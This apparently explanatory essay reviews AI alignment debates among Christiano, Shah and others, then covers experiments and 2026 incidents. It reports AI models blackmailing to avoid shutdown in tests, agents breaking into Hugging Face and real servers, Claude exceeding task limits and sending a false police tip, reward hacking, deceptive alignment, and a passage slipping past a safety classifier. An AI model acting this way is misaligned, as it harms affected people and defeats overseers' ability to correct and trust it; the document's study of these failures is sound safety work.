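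Christiano would invent a method and then try to tell a story in which it fails. In one case, an AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for actions whose videos they would like. If it understands the world better than they do, the best-scoring plan may be to secretly take control of the cameras and show a pleasant fiction. Christiano did not know whether or when this would happen, but nothing he knew ruled it out, so he rejected the method.

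He also checked whether the stories made sense. In another story, an AI predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms, so it never forms concepts that people could use to check its predictions. Christiano noticed that a computer can't fully simulate a world that contains it. But the story still worked if the AI used a simpler model that was still alien to humans, so he went back to improving the method.

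Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent. He thought there was about an even chance that theory would bring no big insights and only experiments would matter. Success would at best give researchers convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw, not a proof of safety.

Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out later in 2021 that people plan for the worst for several reasons and often confuse them. Christiano's reason in 2021 resembles that of cryptographers, who assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. Pace's reason was that something may be working against the builders. Shlegeris agreed that worst-case thinking is appropriate in Pace's case, because a clever adversary will find whatever ten smart reviewers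 miss.

He thought people wrongly applied this reasoning to the training process, which is not an adversary. If half the policies that training might find are good, the builders have an even chance of getting a good one, whereas an adversary choosing among the same policies would always pick a bad one. So it matters a great deal that a scenario is far-fetched when predicting what training will produce, but it matters little when an adversary can bring the scenario about. Unlikely accidents can still deserve attention when there are many of them. If there are a hundred independent ones, each with a one in a thousand chance of happening, the chance of at least one is almost 10 per cent.

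One commenter, who had written a doctoral thesis on worst-case methods, thought most worst-case assumptions would make alignment impossible, and expected many assumptions grounded in experiments to hold up to AGI. Another replied that whether worst-case guarantees are possible depends on the goal. No program can predict well in every possible world, but a program can do nearly as well as the best of a fixed set of strategies in any of them. Not deliberately killing people might be a similarly modest goal. The reply fits Christiano's decision to concentrate on malign failures, though it doesn't show that the goal is achievable.

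### What experiments could teach

Christiano did not think worst-case theory made experiments unnecessary. In December 2022 he debated this with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Alfour expected alignment methods that worked in the laboratory to fail in the real world, where systems might store and represent information in new ways. His example was similar to Christiano's own 2018 warning that training a model against an interpretability tool could make the tool useless.

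Christiano accepted that some tools would break down this way, but thought researchers could find out beforehand. They could train today's models not to think about some subject and check whether the models learn to think about it anyway. He saw no reason why models should become able to evade the tools at about the same time as they become able to cause a catastrophe. He also thought developers would more likely than not avoid this kind of training.

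He was most confident about reward hacking, in which a system scores well by means its designers did not want. He thought researchers could almost certainly study it in the laboratory and measure whether their remedies worked. For deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later, he thought the chance of doing this was somewhat better than even, assuming the problem arises at all. It might never appear in the laboratory, and a model that deceived successfully in real use would give researchers nothing to study.

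Christiano also expected warning shots, such as failed attempts by AI systems to seize control, and thought they would persuade the leading companies to slow down. In his median bad scenario, that slowdown lasted only one or two years. Like Shah, he hoped people would learn from failures they survived, but he worked on theory for the case in which the most important failure comes without warning.

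### ARC's attempt to estimate rare failures

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account of the work at ARC, describes a possible way to avoid needing the 300 billion clean tests. Developers would record structure as it forms in a model's weights during training. A program would use these records, the weights and a description of the likely inputs to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. The developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low, without first having to observe a catastrophe.

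The estimates have to be "mechanistic", which ARC explains as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The author illustrates this by estimating an average score for the whole numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, ordinary sampling gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from the assumption that the scores balance and that one score carries no information about another, then adds only the contribution of the checked numbers. The result is 40/2<sup>30</sup>, which is almost zero and much closer to the truth. The estimate would be poor if the starting assumption were false, but ARC's researchers bet that there would then be a reason, which they could include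 in the estimate.

For one simple type of neural network with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output with less computation than running the network on many random inputs. It passes statistical summaries of the inputs from layer to layer. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that random weights lack. ARC's researchers hope to treat an unusual network as a typical member of a narrower family. For example, AlphaZero's weights would be very unusual among all possible weights, but they are ordinary among those produced by its training program and the rules of its games. Describing the right family would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one. The author conceded that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag".

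Cryptography limits what anyone can learn from a trained model's weights. Most cryptographers believe any program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. In 2024 Christiano and three co-authors applied this to backdoors, where an attacker alters a program to misbehave on a randomly chosen trigger. They proved that a defender can efficiently recognise the trigger if the programs belong to a class that is easy to learn from examples. They also showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for programs in general. This is why ARC's researchers want to watch a model's structure form during training instead of searching for it afterwards.

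The plan still ends by training the model against the estimate, the kind of step Christiano warned about in 2018. Training would favour any model whose risk the estimator understates, so the estimator has to stay accurate under that pressure, and ARC has not yet built one that does. Even an accurate estimate would only give the failure rate over expected inputs. The author argues that sampling is a safe way to learn about those inputs, because nature has not been optimised to fool anyone. But some users will search for an input that causes a disaster, and a low average failure rate would not stop them.

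### Christiano's position in 2026

Christiano heads ARC again after leading AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he also joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three. He called the figures a rough statement of belief. They cannot be compared directly with his 2019 guess, which was about the expected loss of value over the whole future. But he also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which is hard to reconcile with the confidence in the field that Pace had attributed to him.

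Speed was a large part of his concern. He thought that within six months of AI fully automating AI research, the field might make more algorithmic progress than it had in almost a decade. That would leave little time to learn from failures, which Shah relied on.

In November Christiano told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks better grading and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving. Shah had also counted on each generation of AI to help align the next, but he assumed people would have time to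 check the work.

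## What experiments and incidents show about useful but insecure systems

In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, ran an early test of adversarial training, which Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* used an artificial catastrophe that anyone could recognise. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the system was never supposed to output a sentence in which a character got hurt. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the chance that each proposed sentence introduced an injury and blocked the sentence if the chance was too high.

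The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages, mostly harmless fan fiction. It then trained new versions on passages describing injuries that earlier versions had let through. Contractors wrote the first batch of these by hand, and the language model GPT-3 paraphrased that batch to make a second. For the third batch, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

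The classifier became harder to attack. Contractors working by hand needed 20 minutes on average to get an injury past the original version and 44 minutes to get one past the final version. With the tool, the time rose from 13 minutes to 26. The system also stayed useful, since the team could block anything with an estimated injury risk above about 0.2 per cent without making the stories noticeably worse, even though this threw out a quarter of harmless passages.

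Random failures did not become rarer. Every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 passages with injuries in a fresh set of about 100,000. That is roughly one miss in 50,000 passages, whereas a system trusted with a billion irreversible decisions would need a failure rate of about 1 in 100 billion. Needing 26 minutes would not hinder a determined attacker much either.

In September 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* conceded that the work fell "well short" of its aim and that the first announcement was too positive. After the paper came out, a team member took about 40 minutes with the tool to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the risk of injury at 0.10 per cent and let the passage through. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline, so the classifier had seen few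 blatant ones. The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to spot signs of the contractors' attacks, without becoming safer elsewhere. If so, the failure resembled the tunnelling in Pace's prison example, except that nobody was trying to escape.

Redwood Research did not count this as proof that adversarial training fails, because the team had used small models and made avoidable mistakes. The task was also a poor test of Christiano's hope, because the classifier could fail by not understanding a sentence. Christiano had never expected to eliminate such benign failures. For its next tasks, the team wanted a model to be able to cause the catastrophe only by being competent.

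### Forecasting rare failures

If developers cannot remove every rare failure, they might at least predict how many to expect. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to do this with far fewer tests than simple sampling requires. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that it refuses in one test may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The researchers measured the probability of a harmful answer, *p*, for each question in a small test set and converted it into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). They found that for the riskiest 1/*n* of questions, the relationship between log(1/*n*) and ψ is close to a straight line, log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger values of *n*.

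Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions gets a harmful answer about once in 9 million tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 about once in 3,000. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has halved, from 16 to 8. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, the riskiest of 10,000 will get a harmful answer about once in 55 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in seven. A developer who had seen no failures would then have good reason to expect some soon after release.

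The team used 900 requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances to predict the worst case among 90,000. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the settings for this kind of forecast, 72 per cent were that accurate, and about a third underestimated the danger. A simpler statistical method underestimated it 72 per cent of the time.

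The team also generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The team's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no bad choice had been more likely than the good one in testing, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues cautioned that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

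This is evidence for Shah's side, because it lets one kind of rare failure be measured before it does damage. But the forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many questions as the test set, and they assume that the questions people ask after release resemble those in the test. That assumption fails if an attacker adapts to the model, or if the model behaves differently once it detects that nobody is testing it.

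### Training on the test

Anthropic had found that Claude and other companies' models sometimes seriously misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models not to do this. It mainly measured the average rate of misconduct across three scenarios, where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

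Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22 per cent to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Nearly three times as much of this training reduced it to about 1 per cent.

Training on cases like the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits of its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues called such training risky because it removes the symptom that would have alerted developers but leaves most of the problem in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

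Training carried over better with a different kind of example, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Although the AI itself is never tempted in these conversations, training on them matched the best result on the original test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a separate audit. In another experiment, training on a mixture of stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 per cent to 19 per cent.

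The result gives some support to both sides. Pace was right to distrust a developer who patches the one flaw that has shown up. But training on reasons did generalize to situations it had not covered, as one would hope if a model can learn what people want instead of a list of forbidden acts. The team studied small and medium-sized models and did not know whether the methods would work on larger ones. They also did not think the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

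On transparency, OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor can leave misbehaviour that the monitor misses. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

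### Shah's standard for a warning shot

Shah put much of his hope in failures outside the laboratory. When later asked for a concrete example of a warning shot, he described an imaginary company that trains a language model to take restaurant orders and payments. Customers discover that the model gives them a free meal if they mention a painful break-up. The company expects the model to adapt, but within days it has lost millions of dollars and has to put people back on the tills.

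The engineers take a few months to find the cause. In training, the model could not change the price of a meal but had some influence over the tip, so it learned to weight tips a hundred times as heavily as other money. Customers who trick it feel guilty and tip well, so being tricked serves the goal it learned. Safety researchers recognise this as a case of a system that keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal in a new setting, and the example soon spreads through the leading companies.

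The harm in this story is survivable, people notice it almost immediately, and the engineers trace it to something in training that they can change. Shah usually used "warning shot" only for failures with significant economic effects, because he thought companies would respond to large losses even if they had ignored theoretical arguments.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models. The company detected the intrusion and disclosed it in the same week, before it knew whether the intruders had also reached customers' data.

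OpenAI later published a technical report and let researchers from Redwood and METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigate on its premises for six days. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers concluded better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

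Claude models also got into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, all during hacking tests from the same outside supplier. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The cases are therefore less alarming than deliberate attacks on targets the model knew to be real.

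AISI had a different problem in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, where it had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. All of these tests ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so the 21 per cent rate is little guide to ordinary use, but it does show that the behaviour was not extremely rare in that setting.

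The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) were milder. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around limits on what it could read. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the harm minimal, notified the agencies, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

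The known harm from these incidents was therefore survivable, as Shah had hoped, but people were often slow to notice. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and found three of the four cases. It missed the earliest, from January 2026, which came to light only after Anthropic found more transcripts in August. In one of the milder cases, from July, Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, but later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported.

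Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four cases and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to test the search well. A method that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time.

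The early responses mostly dealt with containment. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It then resumed most of its evaluations. These precautions are sensible, but they don't change what the models try to do.

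Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in documents accompanying earlier models. It had also used the general alignment methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but the problems remained. The company has begun research into how they arise, which is closer to what Shah wanted than a patch, but nobody has yet shown that the cause is gone.

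The incidents also count against Shah's argument in the thread that ruthless pursuit of a narrow goal would make a system useless well before human-level ability. Claude is very useful and still sometimes breaks obvious unstated rules. But Anthropic says Claude pursued an assigned task too hard, with no sign of the hidden, long-term influence-seeking that Pace feared. This fits Soares and Garrabrant's argument that a strong search can find harmful shortcuts without any hostility.

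### How gradual progress has been

Shah's case also depended on capability rising without sudden jumps, which METR's figures from November 2026 mostly support. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours, and it is doubling about every 3.6 months.

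That rise is fairly smooth, but the horizon grows tenfold every year. At that rate it nearly quadruples in seven months, about as long as the January break-in went unnoticed. When Shah told the cash-register story, someone objected that a few months was a long time to find the cause. He answered that the system in the story was weak and that AI was not yet speeding up the economy. The same delay matters more now, because developers may have trained a much stronger model before they understand what went wrong with the last one.

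AI may also be shortening the time available by helping with the research. In a second November report, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's contribution. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

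Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the change came very recently or was not reflected in the lab's index of capability.

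Shah, now at Google DeepMind, has since stated the condition more carefully. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which he published with colleagues in April 2025, assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not produce large, sudden jumps in general capability. It does not assume that progress will be gradual from month to month, because AI could speed up the research itself.

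This version is easier to defend than the one in the 2019 thread, and METR's data are consistent with it, but it is also less reassuring. If each tenfold increase in computing power brings a modest improvement, researchers can test their methods on every new generation, but they might have only weeks to do it. Shah and his colleagues planned for the capabilities that the next few increases in scale could plausibly bring and left much stronger systems for later work.

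### When overseers cannot recognise a failure

Every experiment and incident here depended on a person or program recognising a failure. Redwood's contractors could tell when a character had been hurt. Jones and colleagues mostly checked for particular words or multiple-choice answers, and Anthropic used Claude to read transcripts of Claude's actions. If a system understands its work much better than its overseers do, they may not recognise a harmful action even when they see it. A system that hides its failures well would then be just as likely to produce clean results as one that has none.

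More incidents would not settle the matter either, because people can only count the ones they find. A discovered break-in proves that a system is insecure, but a year without one may only mean that the system has become better at avoiding notice. Researchers can imitate the gap between human supervisors and a more capable system by having a weak model supervise a stronger one, but they can score such an experiment only because they know the right answers.
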